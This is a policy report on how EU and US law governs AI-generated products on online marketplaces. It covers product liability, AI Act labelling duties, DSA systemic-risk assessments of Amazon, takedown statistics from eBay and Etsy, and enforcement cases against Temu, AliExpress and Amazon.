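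The Product Liability Directive governs compensation. A new version covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless. The new Directive adds software to the definition of a product, but according to its preamble, liability should not extend to "the content of digital files, such as media files or e-books". Someone poisoned by following an ebook's advice therefore cannot claim compensation under the new Directive.

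The paperback would probably not help her either. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that wrong advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product. The US court in the mushroom encyclopedia case reached much the same result, though in both places a victim may still sue for carelessness.

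The new Directive treats a 3D model as a product if it is a *digital manufacturing file*, which contains the information a machine needs to make an object. If a bicycle part made from a generated file snaps and injures the cyclist, the cyclist may have a claim against the seller of the file. A bicycle model made for a video game is not a manufacturing file.

A victim seeks compensation from the manufacturer, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative before turning to a marketplace. If none of them is in the EU, a company that stores and ships the product for a seller can be liable, including Amazon when it handles outside sellers' stock. A marketplace that only hosts the offer is liable if it appears to be the supplier, in the sense of Article 6(3), and fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of the victim's request. Marketplaces therefore have a good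 reason to know their sellers. The Directive covers injury and damage to property or data, but not sales an author loses to an imitation.

### Who has to label generated content?

The main labelling rules, in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, apply to the makers of AI generators (*providers* under the Act) and to people who use them professionally (*deployers*). Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines, a platform that only spreads content generated by others is neither. The Commission "strongly" encourages such platforms to preserve AI labels, but the Act does not require them to.

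| Who | Duty under Article 50 | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a new generator | Put a machine-readable mark in its output | 2 August 2026 |
| Maker of a generator released before 2 August 2026 | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| Seller who uses a generator as a business | Visibly label deepfakes and some informative text | 2 August 2026 |
| Marketplace that only hosts listings | None | – |

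The dates come from the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, which adds that nobody has to label content generated before 2 August 2026. They reflect the EU's July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The most important amendment delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that this delay did not move the August date for Article 50.

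The amendments also prohibited two more practices from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) describes a ban on intimate deepfakes that took effect that day. The AI Act regulates the supply and use of AI systems, so the ban matters most to a marketplace that offers a generator. A marketplace that only hosts the resulting pictures must still handle them as illegal content under the DSA.

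A marketplace that offers a generator under its own name is a provider and must mark the generator's output, even if the marketplace is based outside the EU. This duty may not apply to Amazon's Kindle Translate. There is an exception for tools that do not substantially change the meaning of the user's input, and Amazon could argue that a faithful translation preserves that meaning.

Sellers who regularly earn money from what they generate are deployers and have to label *deepfakes*. Under the Act, a deepfake can show an object, an animal or a place as well as a person, and under the guidelines its subject need not be real if it could plausibly exist. A photorealistic stock picture of an imaginary tennis player may therefore need a label if its audience would expect a real photograph.

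The guidelines also count a product picture as a deepfake if it makes the item look better than it is, which covers the AI picture of a handmade chair that looks nicer than the real chair. The pictures of impossible flowers are a less clear case, because the guidelines exclude pictures of life forms that biology does not recognise if they have "no potential to mislead". Thousands of people bought the seeds, so the pictures evidently misled them.

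Buyers must get the label by the time they first see the picture. Etsy puts its AI disclosure in the listing description, which a buyer may read only after seeing the picture in search results, so its sellers may have to put the label on the picture itself. If the picture is evidently a work of art, they can label it less prominently.

Text needs a label only if someone publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. Romance novels do not need one, and neither do most of the other books in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample of genre fiction. Informative text is also exempt if someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it and either a knowledgeable person has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, or an editor has had control over it.

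The guidelines do not bind the courts. The European Commission approved their content in July and intended them to apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, describes them as adopted and offers them in more than twenty languages.

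### The printed shirt and the foraging guide

Etsy has no duty to look for the shirt with a generated film character. Once the studio sends a notice, the copying should be obvious enough that Etsy counts as knowing about it, so Etsy must remove the listing promptly to keep its safe harbour.

Since *Cox*, ignoring the notice would not by itself make Etsy liable in the United States, but it could in the EU. In *YouTube and Cyando*, the Court of Justice held that a platform can itself infringe copyright if it knows of a specific illegal upload and does not promptly remove it. The listing displays the picture online, so the studio could use the same argument against Etsy. The studio could also find the seller's name and address on the listing if he is a trader. Etsy would have to write to all the shirt's recent buyers. None of this depends on the AI Act, which probably does not require a label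 because nobody would mistake a cartoon character for a real person.

The foraging guide is a harder case, because a book that gives deadly advice isn't necessarily illegal. But if the seller invented the mycologist named on the cover, he misled buyers about the author's expertise, which EU consumer law forbids. Any reader could report the listing, and Amazon would have to remove it or risk losing its safe harbour. If Article 30 and the related duties apply to KDP, Amazon would also have to contact everyone who bought the guide in the past six months. For this product, that message may matter more than the removal, because it could warn people who already own the book before they rely on it.

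But if the seller uses his own name, makes no false claims about his expertise and fails to notice that the machine-generated guide lists a poisonous mushroom as edible, it is much less clear that the guide is illegal content. Amazon may therefore have no duty to remove it or warn anyone. If the guide counts as informing the public about health and no expert has reviewed it, the AI Act might require a label disclosing that a machine wrote it. That label would not identify the poisonous mushroom.

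## What do the EU systemic-risk duties add, and do they reach generated products?

A foraging guide with a deadly error may be lawful, in which case Amazon need not remove it in the EU when a reader complains. But Amazon is a very large online platform under the DSA, so it has to assess and reduce the risks that its service as a whole creates. These systemic-risk duties cover illegal generated products. They probably also cover lawful ones that endanger health or invade people's privacy on a large scale, but probably not books that are merely bad. Many marketplaces that sell generated products are too small to have these duties.

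### Which marketplaces have the duties?

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), anyone who sees content on a platform counts towards the threshold of 45 million monthly users, even if they never buy anything. Platforms run by companies too large to count as small must publish their average monthly users over the past six months at least twice a year. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a platform of its designation, and the Commission ends the designation if the platform stays below the threshold for a year.

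The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the Commission, lists 23 very large platforms that submitted risk assessments in the year to February 2026. Five are marketplaces for goods: AliExpress, Amazon, Shein, Temu and Zalando. Etsy, eBay, Redbubble, Kobo, CGTrader and Civitai are not on the list. Civitai has about 12 million monthly visitors, far too few for designation even if all of them were European.

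Google Shopping is on the list, and it shows products from many smaller shops. If a generated shirt from Etsy appears there, Google has to consider the risks of showing such products, although Etsy has no systemic-risk duty for selling them.

Two marketplaces have challenged their designation in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. Zalando sells its own stock alongside outside sellers' goods, and only people who see the outside sellers' offers count towards the threshold. It had reported more than 83 million users but argued that only about 30 million of them counted. In September 2025, the Court ruled against Zalando, holding that the Commission could count all the users because the company could not show which of them had seen only its own goods. Zalando said it would appeal.

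Amazon argued that the duties violated its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business, but the Court dismissed its case on 19 November 2025. According to *DSA* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the duties do interfere with that freedom, partly because they are expensive, but the interference is justified. The Court found that lawmakers made no "manifest error" in thinking that very large marketplaces could pose systemic risks by spreading illegal content or harming consumers. Under this lenient test, the Court did not have to find that Amazon's store actually creates such risks.

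Amazon said it intended to appeal, according to *Amazon loses legal challenge to imposition of EU's strictest digital rules* (2025). An appeal does not by itself suspend a designation. Amazon's *Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, updated on 30 November 2026, still describes the company as subject to the duties.

### The yearly cycle

| Step | Article | What the platform has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 34 | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to affect them critically |
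| Mitigation | 35 | Take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks |
| Audit | 37 | Pay for an independent audit each year and respond to its recommendations within a month |
| Researcher access | 40 | Give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks |
| Publication | 42 | Publish the assessment, the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit, minus confidential parts |
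| Fines | 74 | Pay up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover if the Commission finds a breach |

Article 34 groups the risks under four headings: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, public debate and public security; and a fourth that includes public health, gender-based violence, the protection of children and people's well-being.

Researchers could use their access to platform data to check how many KDP sellers obey Amazon's rule on declaring AI-generated content. They could ask the regulator in Luxembourg, where Amazon has its EU base, to approve a request for the answers sellers gave Amazon about their use of AI. They could then compare those answers with the results of an AI-text detector. The study would have to concern a systemic risk, and Amazon could object that the data would reveal trade secrets.

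Researchers also have a right to collect data that is already public. After its 2025 audit, Amazon promised in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) to ensure by the end of that year that the terms of use in all its EU stores allow researchers to do so with automated tools.

### How this differs from liability

A platform can breach Article 34 by assessing risks carelessly, even if it is not liable for any product. It can also comply and still sell a book that leads to someone being poisoned, since the law requires it to reduce risks, not eliminate them.

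Fines do not compensate victims. Article 54 lets users of a service claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA, but a poisoned reader would have to prove that a better risk assessment would have kept the guide from reaching her. An imitated author who does not use the marketplace has a further problem, because Article 54 mentions only users.

The duty can still make a marketplace check products that it would not check under a liability rule. In Hua and Spier's model, a marketplace screens only if the damages it expects from a harmful sale exceed its fee. A fine depends on how well the marketplace manages the risk. Suppose a company with €10 billion in turnover could face a €60 million fine, a tenth of the maximum. If better screening reduces the chance of that fine by two percentage points a year, the screening is worth €1.2 million a year. That would pay for experts to check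 60,000 foraging guides and health books at €20 each, even if the commission on those books would not cover the cost.

### The argument that generated products are covered

The DSA became law in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and Article 34 does not mention AI. The argument that it covers generated products goes like this:

1. Article 34 covers risks from the way people use a platform, including what sellers upload.
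2. It lists illegal content as a risk, and many generated products are illegal or infringing.
3. It separately lists harm to consumer protection, privacy, human dignity and public health, which a lawful product can also cause.
4. It requires platforms to consider how their recommendations and advertising affect these risks.
5. Article 35 suggests marking deceptive generated media as a way to reduce them.

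Amazon might dispute the first step for KDP books by arguing that it sells them itself. But the authors supply the text, cover and description, so the books look more like content from users than Amazon's own stock.

The second step is the best supported, because a shirt that infringes copyright is illegal content whether a person or a machine made the picture. According to the European Board for Digital Services, some platforms report that users may increasingly generate content that reproduces existing works without permission.

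The third step matters most for lawful products. Since illegal content has its own heading, the headings for rights and health would add little if they covered only illegal products. The foraging guide is a good example of a lawful product that can endanger health. Under the DSA's preamble, platforms should consider how many people a risk could affect and whether the harm is reversible. Few people buy any one guide, but a reader who loses her liver suffers irreversible harm.

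A platform could itself cause the harm through its recommendations. If Amazon's algorithm favours frequent releases, as the novelist Coral Hart says, it rewards the speed that text generators make possible, and Amazon should assess the effect. It could then change the ranking without judging individual books. Amazon (2025) describes some of the factors behind its search results, including past purchases, how well a product matches the search, and shipping costs. It does not mention how often an author publishes, but the list is incomplete. The Commission fined Temu in May 2026 partly because Temu had not properly assessed, as Article 34 requires, how its recommender systems could spread illegal products, according to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

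The marking measure in Article 35(1)(k) covers generated images, audio and video that noticeably resemble real people, objects, places or events and falsely appear authentic. A platform would mark them prominently and give users an easy way to flag them. The measure covers the AI picture that makes a handmade chair look nicer than it is, but not a cartoon character on a shirt or any generated text.

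Marking is only one of several measures that Article 35 says platforms may take. But Article 35 would still require a very large marketplace that found many deceptive pictures in its listings to deal with them effectively, which goes further than the AI Act's labelling rules.

### The argument against

Article 34 does not list poor quality as a systemic risk. A reader who pays €4 for a dull romance that was honestly described has wasted her money, but nobody has violated her rights. An author who loses sales to that romance could invoke her right to intellectual property or her freedom to run a business, since the article's list of fundamental rights is not exhaustive, but neither protects her from a lawful competitor.

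Reimers and Waldfogel's estimates suggest that readers have gained slightly from AI books, although millions of bad books could harm consumers together, even if no single one does, by making good books harder to find.

A broader objection is that platforms cannot tell what the duties require. The DSA does not define "systemic risk", a term better known from banking, where one failure can cause others. EU Law Analysis (2026) argues that the Amazon judgment rejects one comparison with financial law but leaves room for a looser one. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) calls the risk-assessment duties "vaguely defined" and says they rely on "self-incrimination", since a platform has to explain why its own service is dangerous and then wait for the Commission to decide whether it has done enough. The Board has not helped much, because its second yearly report describes what platforms do about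 risks without calling any of it good practice.

Lawmakers had a reason to be vague, because a precise list from 2022 would probably have missed most of the problems this report covers, including weekly batches of machine-written biographies. But vague duties are hard to enforce against a platform that never mentions generated products, because it can argue that it did not have to. Slaughter and May worry about a different problem, which is that platforms may try to comply and fail.

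On balance, the argument that the systemic-risk duties cover generated products succeeds for illegal and infringing products, and for deceptive ones that break consumer law. It is reasonable for lawful products that threaten health or privacy on a large scale, but it fails for products whose only fault is poor quality.

### What Amazon reports

The published version of Amazon's 2025 assessment is 47 pages long and does not mention generated products for sale. Its section on AI covers only features Amazon has added to its own store, and Amazon rates those features as consistently low-risk.

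Amazon argues that harmful information in a book spreads only to the people who buy it, just as in a physical bookshop, and that the sale of illegal goods therefore creates no systemic risk. Three months later, the General Court held that lawmakers could reasonably think otherwise. Amazon's argument also overlooks that anyone can see a book's cover, description and free preview without buying it.

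Three of Amazon's other conclusions leave little room for generated books:

- **Consumer protection:** Amazon says it has no evidence of risks to consumers beyond those from illegal goods, so it assesses the two together. A lawful book that disappoints its buyers therefore drops out.
- **Private life:** Amazon says it is not foreseeable that anyone would use a shop in a way that harms this right. It wrote this before Kashmir Hill found the biography of herself.
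- **Public health:** Amazon says nobody could use its store for a health disinformation campaign, because it does not distribute content that people consume while browsing. A careless foraging guide can poison its buyer without any campaign.

Amazon's defences against infringement also suit brands better than authors. Amazon says it blocked more than 99% of suspected infringing listings in 2024 before a brand had to report them. Much of this protection depends on Brand Registry, a free service for owners of registered trademarks, and many authors have not registered their names. When Amazon removes a listing, no seller can offer that product again without a successful appeal. That works against a counterfeit toner cartridge, but it doesn't block a newly generated book, which gets a new listing. Amazon acknowledges that sellers evade removals by changing a product's brand or identifier, and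 says it uses text and image rules to catch them.

Amazon says it removed over 3.1 million products under its rules on controversial products in 2024 "until July", but on the next page it gives a seemingly inconsistent figure of over 2.6 million for 2024.

### What the auditor checked

KPMG's *Independent practitioner's assurance report concerning Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) did not fail Amazon on its risk assessment, although an independent audit might be expected to catch what a platform leaves out. It gave Amazon an overall rating of "Negative" for the year to June 2025, but a single failure is enough for that rating. Amazon failed seven of 88 requirements for at least part of the year. Those seven concerned its handling of notices, the reasons it gave for restrictions and the enforcement of its terms.

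KPMG examined the August 2024 assessment. It checked that Amazon had covered every type of risk and every factor in Article 34, read meeting minutes and questionnaires, and found that Amazon had followed a "diligent approach". It considered Amazon's controls over the process only partly sufficient, so it also ran its own tests. This kind of audit can show that the assessment has a section on consumer protection, but it is much less likely to show that the section should have discussed generated books.

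KPMG noted that Amazon had identified no new mitigation measures, because Amazon considered its existing ones good enough. KPMG recorded "no occurrences" under Article 35(1), the main duty to reduce risks, and assessed only the design of Amazon's process for meeting that duty. It did check the existing measures as part of its work on the risk assessment.

### What Shein and Temu report

The European Board for Digital Services quotes the 2025 assessments of two other marketplaces, Shein and Temu. Shein describes sellers who offer fake designer clothes or list products under someone else's trademark. Temu describes traders outside the EU who may not know EU rules on safety and intellectual property. Neither quoted passage distinguishes generated designs from other infringing goods.

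The Board's own summary has more about AI, but little about generated products. Marketplaces told the Board that generative AI lets people write realistic fake reviews in bulk. The Board mentions no measure aimed at generated products in its section on what marketplaces do about risks, but some general measures could still help by making it harder for a seller to list, for example, a thousand generated shirts. Some marketplaces require sellers to prove that they hold the rights before they list a product, and some pay outside firms to monitor listings and limit large-scale, repeated uploads.

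### The biography and the deepfake

Suppose "John Crane Miller" also used Amazon's German store to sell the ten biographies of journalists that he published in one week of 2025. The books are full of harmless mistakes and break no law, so the heading for illegal content does not apply. The journalists' best argument is that the books affect their private lives. One book would hardly be a systemic risk, but one seller publishing ten in a week suggests that the same thing could happen to thousands of people, and Amazon's service makes this easy.

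Amazon should therefore at least assess the problem. After Hill's 2026 article, it can no longer plausibly call such books unforeseeable. In September 2026 Amazon tightened its limit on new titles, so the man who published the ten biographies could no longer publish them all in one week from a single account. The tighter limit would count as a way to reduce the risk, whatever Amazon's reason for it. But even a perfect assessment would not give any of the ten journalists a right to have her biography removed.

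A sexual deepfake made to order is a much clearer case in law. It is illegal in much of the EU, violates the depicted woman's dignity and privacy, and is a form of gender-based violence, so it falls under three of the four headings in Article 34. A very large marketplace that let customers post requests for such pictures would have to assess the risk and act on it, even if no victim had complained.

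However, the sites that take these orders are usually small. Civitai had rules against sexual requests for real people and enforced them badly. A risk assessment and an audit should reveal that kind of failure, but Civitai has too few users to be designated, so it has to do neither. The woman may get more help from Google or Bing, which do have systemic-risk duties. Some search engine providers told the Board they have a procedure for removing sexual deepfakes from their results. Removal makes the picture harder to find, but the site can keep taking orders.

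## How much enforcement occurs in the United States?

Marketplaces remove millions of listings a year after complaints, many from copyright and trademark owners. Federal agencies have brought only a few cases against marketplaces, and none seems to concern a machine-generated product. It is hard to estimate what share of offending products these removals and cases catch, because nobody knows how many are on sale.

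### Why a count of removals is not enough

In 2025, eBay removed about 7.9 million suspected counterfeit or prohibited items without waiting for a complaint, according to its *Global Transparency Report 2025* (2026). Its *2024 Global Transparency Report* reported 4.5 million for 2024. By contrast, Etsy's *2024 Transparency Report* (2025) records 25% fewer removals for policy violations than in 2023.

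eBay presents its rise as progress. Etsy presents its fall as progress too, explaining that fewer bad listings were left over from the year before and that its software made fewer mistakes. Both companies may be right, but removals also rise when more sellers break the rules, and fall when a marketplace stops looking.

The next table compares two invented marketplaces that remove the same number of listings.

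| | Marketplace A | Marketplace B |
|---|---|---|
| Offending listings | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Offending listings removed | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Innocent listings removed | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Total removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of offending listings caught | 90% | 5% |
| Share of removals that were correct | 90% | 50% |

Two marketplaces could each truthfully announce 10,000 removals and still differ in how well they enforce their rules. Comparing them would require checking a random sample of the listings still on sale and another of the listings removed. Sampling the listings still on sale is expensive because most offences are rare. If one listing in a thousand infringes, experts who check 10,000 will find about ten that do, and chance could easily make that four or sixteen. Sampling only foraging guides or superhero shirts would cost less, but the result would apply only to those products.

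A good measure would also count sales before removal, which numbered in the tens of thousands for the seller of imaginary rose seeds. It would also separate machine-generated products from other goods, which eBay and Etsy do not do in these figures.

Some marketplaces publish the percentage of offending listings they blocked, but these figures can't include listings that nobody noticed. eBay says it blocked 98.2% of prohibited listings before they appeared. According to Manchester (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Amazon blocked 99.9% of suspected infringing listings before a brand reported them. If Amazon blocked 999,000 listings and brands reported another 1,000, its figure would be 99.9% even if a further 50,000 infringing listings stayed up unnoticed. Amazon would then have blocked only about 95% of the total.

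### Who sends notices, and what happens to them

The figures below are worldwide, since the two companies do not give separate totals for the United States.

| | eBay, 2025 | Etsy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Listings on sale at the end of the year | 2.5 billion | More than 100 million |
| Removed after rights owners' reports | About 2.7 million | About 832,000 |
| Caught by the company's own systems | 56 million blocked over intellectual property | About 402,000 removed as possible counterfeits |
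| Accounts closed or suspended | More than 55,000, for infringement or prohibited items | 26,754, for repeat infringement or counterfeiting |

Etsy removed listings equal to about 0.8% of its stock after reports from rights owners, and eBay removed about 0.1%. Etsy's higher rate doesn't show that it enforces more strictly, because eBay blocks far more listings before rights owners can see them, and fan-made designs may be more common on Etsy.

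Amazon reports on its web page *Our Impact* that the number of valid infringement notices from brands has fallen by around 35% since 2020, without giving a total. It attributes the fall to its software blocking more bad listings. That is plausible, but the number would also fall if brands gave up reporting or if Amazon accepted fewer notices as valid. Amazon also says it seized more than 15 million counterfeit products in 2025. Those are physical goods, so the figure doesn't measure enforcement against ebooks.

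Etsy's *2014 Transparency Report* counted 6,997 notices, which led Etsy to remove 176,137 listings from 42,526 sellers. The removed listings were about 0.5% of the total, and Etsy warned that not all of them infringed. By 2024, the number of notices had risen twelvefold to 85,591, while the number of listings removed had risen almost fivefold.

The spread of image generators has not produced a consistent change in enforcement. Etsy received 30% fewer reports in 2024 than in 2023, even as generators improved quickly. It had introduced stricter requirements for people who report on an owner's behalf, which may have deterred some of them. At eBay, removals after outside reports rose from 2.1 million in 2022 (*Transparency Report 2023*, 2023) to 4.3 million in 2025. Both figures include reports from ordinary users as well as rights owners. The labels on eBay's figures need care, because the company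 admitted in the 2023 report that it had mislabelled its 2021 total as notices from rights owners alone.

Companies disclose less about how quickly they act on reports. According to Etsy's *2022 Transparency Report*, its staff reviewed 80% of flags within two working days and all of them within four, on average. Those flags covered every kind of policy violation, so Etsy may have handled copyright notices faster or slower. eBay says only that it removes reported listings "promptly".

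There is some indirect evidence of how accurate infringement reports are, but no error rate. In 2024, Etsy rejected 15% of infringement reports, and senders withdrew another 5%. Some of the rejected reports may have been correct, because Etsy also rejects reports that have too little detail or come from people who cannot prove that they act for the rights owner.

Sellers filed counter-notices against 9% of copyright reports that year. Etsy's *2019 Transparency Report* gave a figure of 4.7%, but that was a share of listings, not reports, so the two figures aren't comparable. An innocent seller may choose not to file a counter-notice because a $20 print isn't worth a dispute that could end in court. The legal right to file one covers only copyright, and trademarks accounted for 38% of Etsy's intellectual property takedowns in 2024.

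Etsy also says it improved the precision of its own controls by 70%, but it gives no starting point. If that means the share of correct flags rose by 70%, it could have gone from 50% to 85%, or from 10% to 17%. Appeals would better show how often Etsy is wrong. *Etsy to Work on Letting Sellers Appeal Listing Policy Violations* (Steiner, 2026) reports that sellers can appeal the removal of a single listing only if Etsy removed it under its Creativity Standards, but that Etsy plans to extend such appeals to most of its policies by the end of 2026. If Etsy publishes how many appeals succeed, outsiders will have their first useful figure on its wrongful removals.

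Outside assessments have mostly examined the rules. The Copyright Office concluded in its 2020 review that the notice system had become unbalanced against rights owners. Goodyear (2026) examines platforms' trademark takedown policies, for which case law offers little guidance. Better policies may lead to better decisions, but confirming that would require checking the decisions themselves.

### Have takedowns changed since *Cox*?

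Since the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026, marketplaces that ignore copyright notices have had less reason to fear contributory liability claims. Marketplaces might therefore have become slower to remove copied products.

Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government a few weeks later mostly expected marketplaces to keep removing reported listings. In *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026), Suzanne Hengl of the law firm Baker Botts predicts no "material shift" in online enforcement. Another lawyer, Jeffrey Wakolbinger, expects any respectable marketplace to keep acting on notices, partly because big platforms don't want a reputation for piracy. These are informed guesses, and Wakolbinger's argument about reputation applies better to Amazon than to a small, little-known site.

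eBay's and Etsy's latest annual reports cover 2025, before the ruling, so they cannot settle the question yet. The 2026 totals will combine almost three months before the ruling with nine months after it. Monthly figures would be much more useful if they included the number of notices received, the share that led to removal and the time each removal took. The number of removals alone could fall because owners had stopped sending notices, even if the marketplace still acted on every notice it received.

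Trademark notices would make a good comparison, because *Cox* was about copyright. If a marketplace became slower at handling copyright notices but not trademark notices, the ruling would be the likely cause. Goldberg and Lam used the same method when they compared branded and unbranded images. The test would be weaker if the marketplace had one team for both kinds of notice, or if it expected courts to extend *Cox* to trademarks.

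### What federal agencies have done

| Date | Agency and company | What the agency alleged or found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | FTC and Justice Department, Temu | Poor tools for reporting sellers, and missing seller details | $2 million penalty |
| May 2026 | FTC, 12 "nudify" websites | Possible breaches of the Take It Down Act | Warning letters |
| October 2026 | FTC, GOAT | Broken refund promises and poor shipping practices | More than $100,000 sent to buyers |
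| November 2026 | CPSC, Amazon | Responsibility for more than 400,000 hazardous items | Court upheld the CPSC's orders |

The Temu case was the first under the INFORM Consumers Act. According to the FTC, Temu at first gave buyers no way to report suspicious activity by telephone, and later provided one that was hard to reach. Until November 2024, it offered no reporting tool on listings inside its shopping games, where buyers spin wheels and earn coupons. It also did not clearly display required seller information in those games or on its mobile website.

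The Justice Department (2025) says the settlement also requires Temu to adopt measures to comply with the Act in future. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to *Amidst Scrutiny of E-Commerce Platforms, FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case*, so $2 million is less than the maximum penalty for 38 violations. State attorneys general can seek penalties of the same size.

The complaint was about reporting tools and seller details, not the goods. A marketplace could fully comply with the order and still sell thousands of infringing shirts, although buyers could report them more easily. Greenberg Traurig's *First INFORM Consumers Act Enforcement* (2025) reports that two senators, Dick Durbin and Bill Cassidy, wrote to marketplaces in 2025 to ask how they were complying with the Act. The FTC does not seem to have brought a second case under the Act by early December 2026.

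The FTC has also acted against marketplaces for their own dealings with customers. *FTC Sends $100,000 in Refunds to GOAT Customers* (2026) describes payments to buyers GOAT had not refunded. In August 2026, the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon for allegedly overcharging its advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. If the FTC wins, Amazon could lose far more money than Temu did in its case, but it would have no new reason to check sellers' books or designs.

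The product-safety case did concern outside sellers' goods, but it has been very slow. The CPSC authorised its complaint against Amazon in July 2021 and took three years to decide it. The National Law Review reports that the agency issued a further order in January 2025, covering items such as hairdryers without protection against electrocution. The agency then suspended the order, according to a brief from Amazon quoted in Product Safety Letter's *Amazon Repeats View that Anti-Firing Restriction Negates CPSC Actions* (2025). The court ruled for the agency in November 2026, more than five years after the complaint. Amazon had told Consumer Reports in 2024 that buyers had already received recalls and refunds for these items, so the delay may have mattered less to them than to buyers of other unsafe products.

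Regulators can get a product removed much faster by asking the marketplace to remove it. In 2025, 165 authorities around the world had access to eBay's portal for regulators, and their reports led eBay to remove 21,152 listings. Reports from rights owners led it to remove nearly 130 times as many.

### Sexual deepfakes

The Take It Down Act's removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) reports that the FTC, which had previously sent reminders, issued warnings the next day. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that it wrote to 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Those sites supply the generated images themselves rather than hosting outside sellers, so they are not marketplaces. The FTC told them the letters were not formal findings that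 they had broken the law.

A month later, the headline of Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) described enforcement as "in full swing". But as of early December, the FTC does not seem to have brought a case against any platform under the Act, though it may be investigating some privately. In September, the FTC was still asking people, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline.

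The threat of a penalty could still deter a small site. The requests that Ghosh and colleagues studied on Civitai, adult or not, paid out about $27,300 in total. One violation of the Take It Down Act can bring a penalty of up to $53,088, almost twice as much. If the site kept 10% of the payments as commission, it would earn $2,730. A 6% chance of a single maximum penalty would exceed that income, with an expected loss of about $3,185.

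Prosecutors have moved faster against people who make such images. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that James Strahler received 15 years in prison in the first sentencing under the Act. His crimes involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. His sentence is therefore a poor guide to the penalty for selling a single deepfake, and it imposed no duty on any site.

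### Who can get a product removed?

The system works best for an owner with a clear legal right and the staff to look for copies. About 75,000 rights owners have joined eBay's reporting programme, and removals in 2025 averaged 36 per owner. On Etsy, each report processed in 2024 led to the removal of about ten listings on average. A film studio can pay someone to search for its characters every week and report any copies. A novelist has the same right to send a notice, but she has to find each copy herself. Neither eBay nor Etsy publishes figures on how often individual authors succeed.

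Copyright and trademark accounted for 97% of Etsy's intellectual property takedowns. Someone who complains about a generated imitation of her style, or a dull biography of herself, has no claim under either, but she can still report the product under the marketplace's own rules. eBay removed 1.6 million listings in 2025 after ordinary users complained, which shows that a complaint can succeed without a legal right behind it. eBay doesn't say how many complaints it received, so the success rate is unknown.

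Buyers are more likely to get a refund than to get the product removed. Etsy promises a refund if an eligible item arrives late or damaged, or does not match its description. In 2024, buyers and sellers typically settled 87% of order problems without Etsy's involvement. The refund policy helps a buyer who orders rainbow roses and receives grass, but not one who overlooks an extra finger in a generated print that matches its listing. Refunding one customer also does not stop the seller from selling the product to others.

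## How much enforcement occurs in the European Union?

In 2026 the European Commission fined two marketplaces under the Digital Services Act (DSA), Temu for €200 million and AliExpress for €550 million. Temu's penalty in the United States under the INFORM Consumers Act was $2 million. In its announcements, the Commission mentioned chargers, toys, cosmetics and counterfeit clothing, but not generated products. Some of the clothing may have had generated designs, but the cases did not depend on how it was made. The Commission objected to how the two companies assess and control risks, and much of its reasoning would also apply to a marketplace that sells generated books or shirts.

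### The Temu fine

Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, had 130 million European users in 2025. The Commission sent it formal requests for information in June and October 2024, opened proceedings on 31 October 2024 and issued preliminary findings in July 2025. It fined Temu on 28 May 2026.

The European Commission fined Temu because its 2024 risk assessment fell short of what Article 34 requires, not because it sold any particular product. According to the Commission, the company relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own store, and seriously underestimated how often consumers come across illegal items. Temu also failed to examine properly how its recommender systems and affiliated influencers could spread illegal products.

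Amazon's 2025 assessment may have a similar weakness because it compares Amazon's store to a physical bookshop, which is a claim about shops in general. If the Commission held Amazon to the same standard as Temu, Amazon would need evidence from its own store, such as complaints about health books or how many people read those books' free previews.

Some of the evidence against Temu came from mystery shopping, in which an independent testing organisation bought products for the Commission as if it were an ordinary customer. A "very high percentage" of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests. A "high percentage" of the baby toys posed medium to high risks, because they contained too much of certain chemicals or had loose parts that could suffocate a child. The Commission's announcement doesn't give the percentages or the number of products tested. Data from customs and market surveillance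 authorities also showed high rates of non-compliance in the categories they tested.

These results are good evidence that Temu had underestimated the problem, but they do not show what share of all its products was illegal, because chargers and baby toys are riskier than most goods. The Commission also concluded that consumers are "very likely to encounter" illegal items on Temu, which could be true even if such items were fairly rare. If one listing in a hundred were illegal, a shopper who looked at 200 would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one illegal item.

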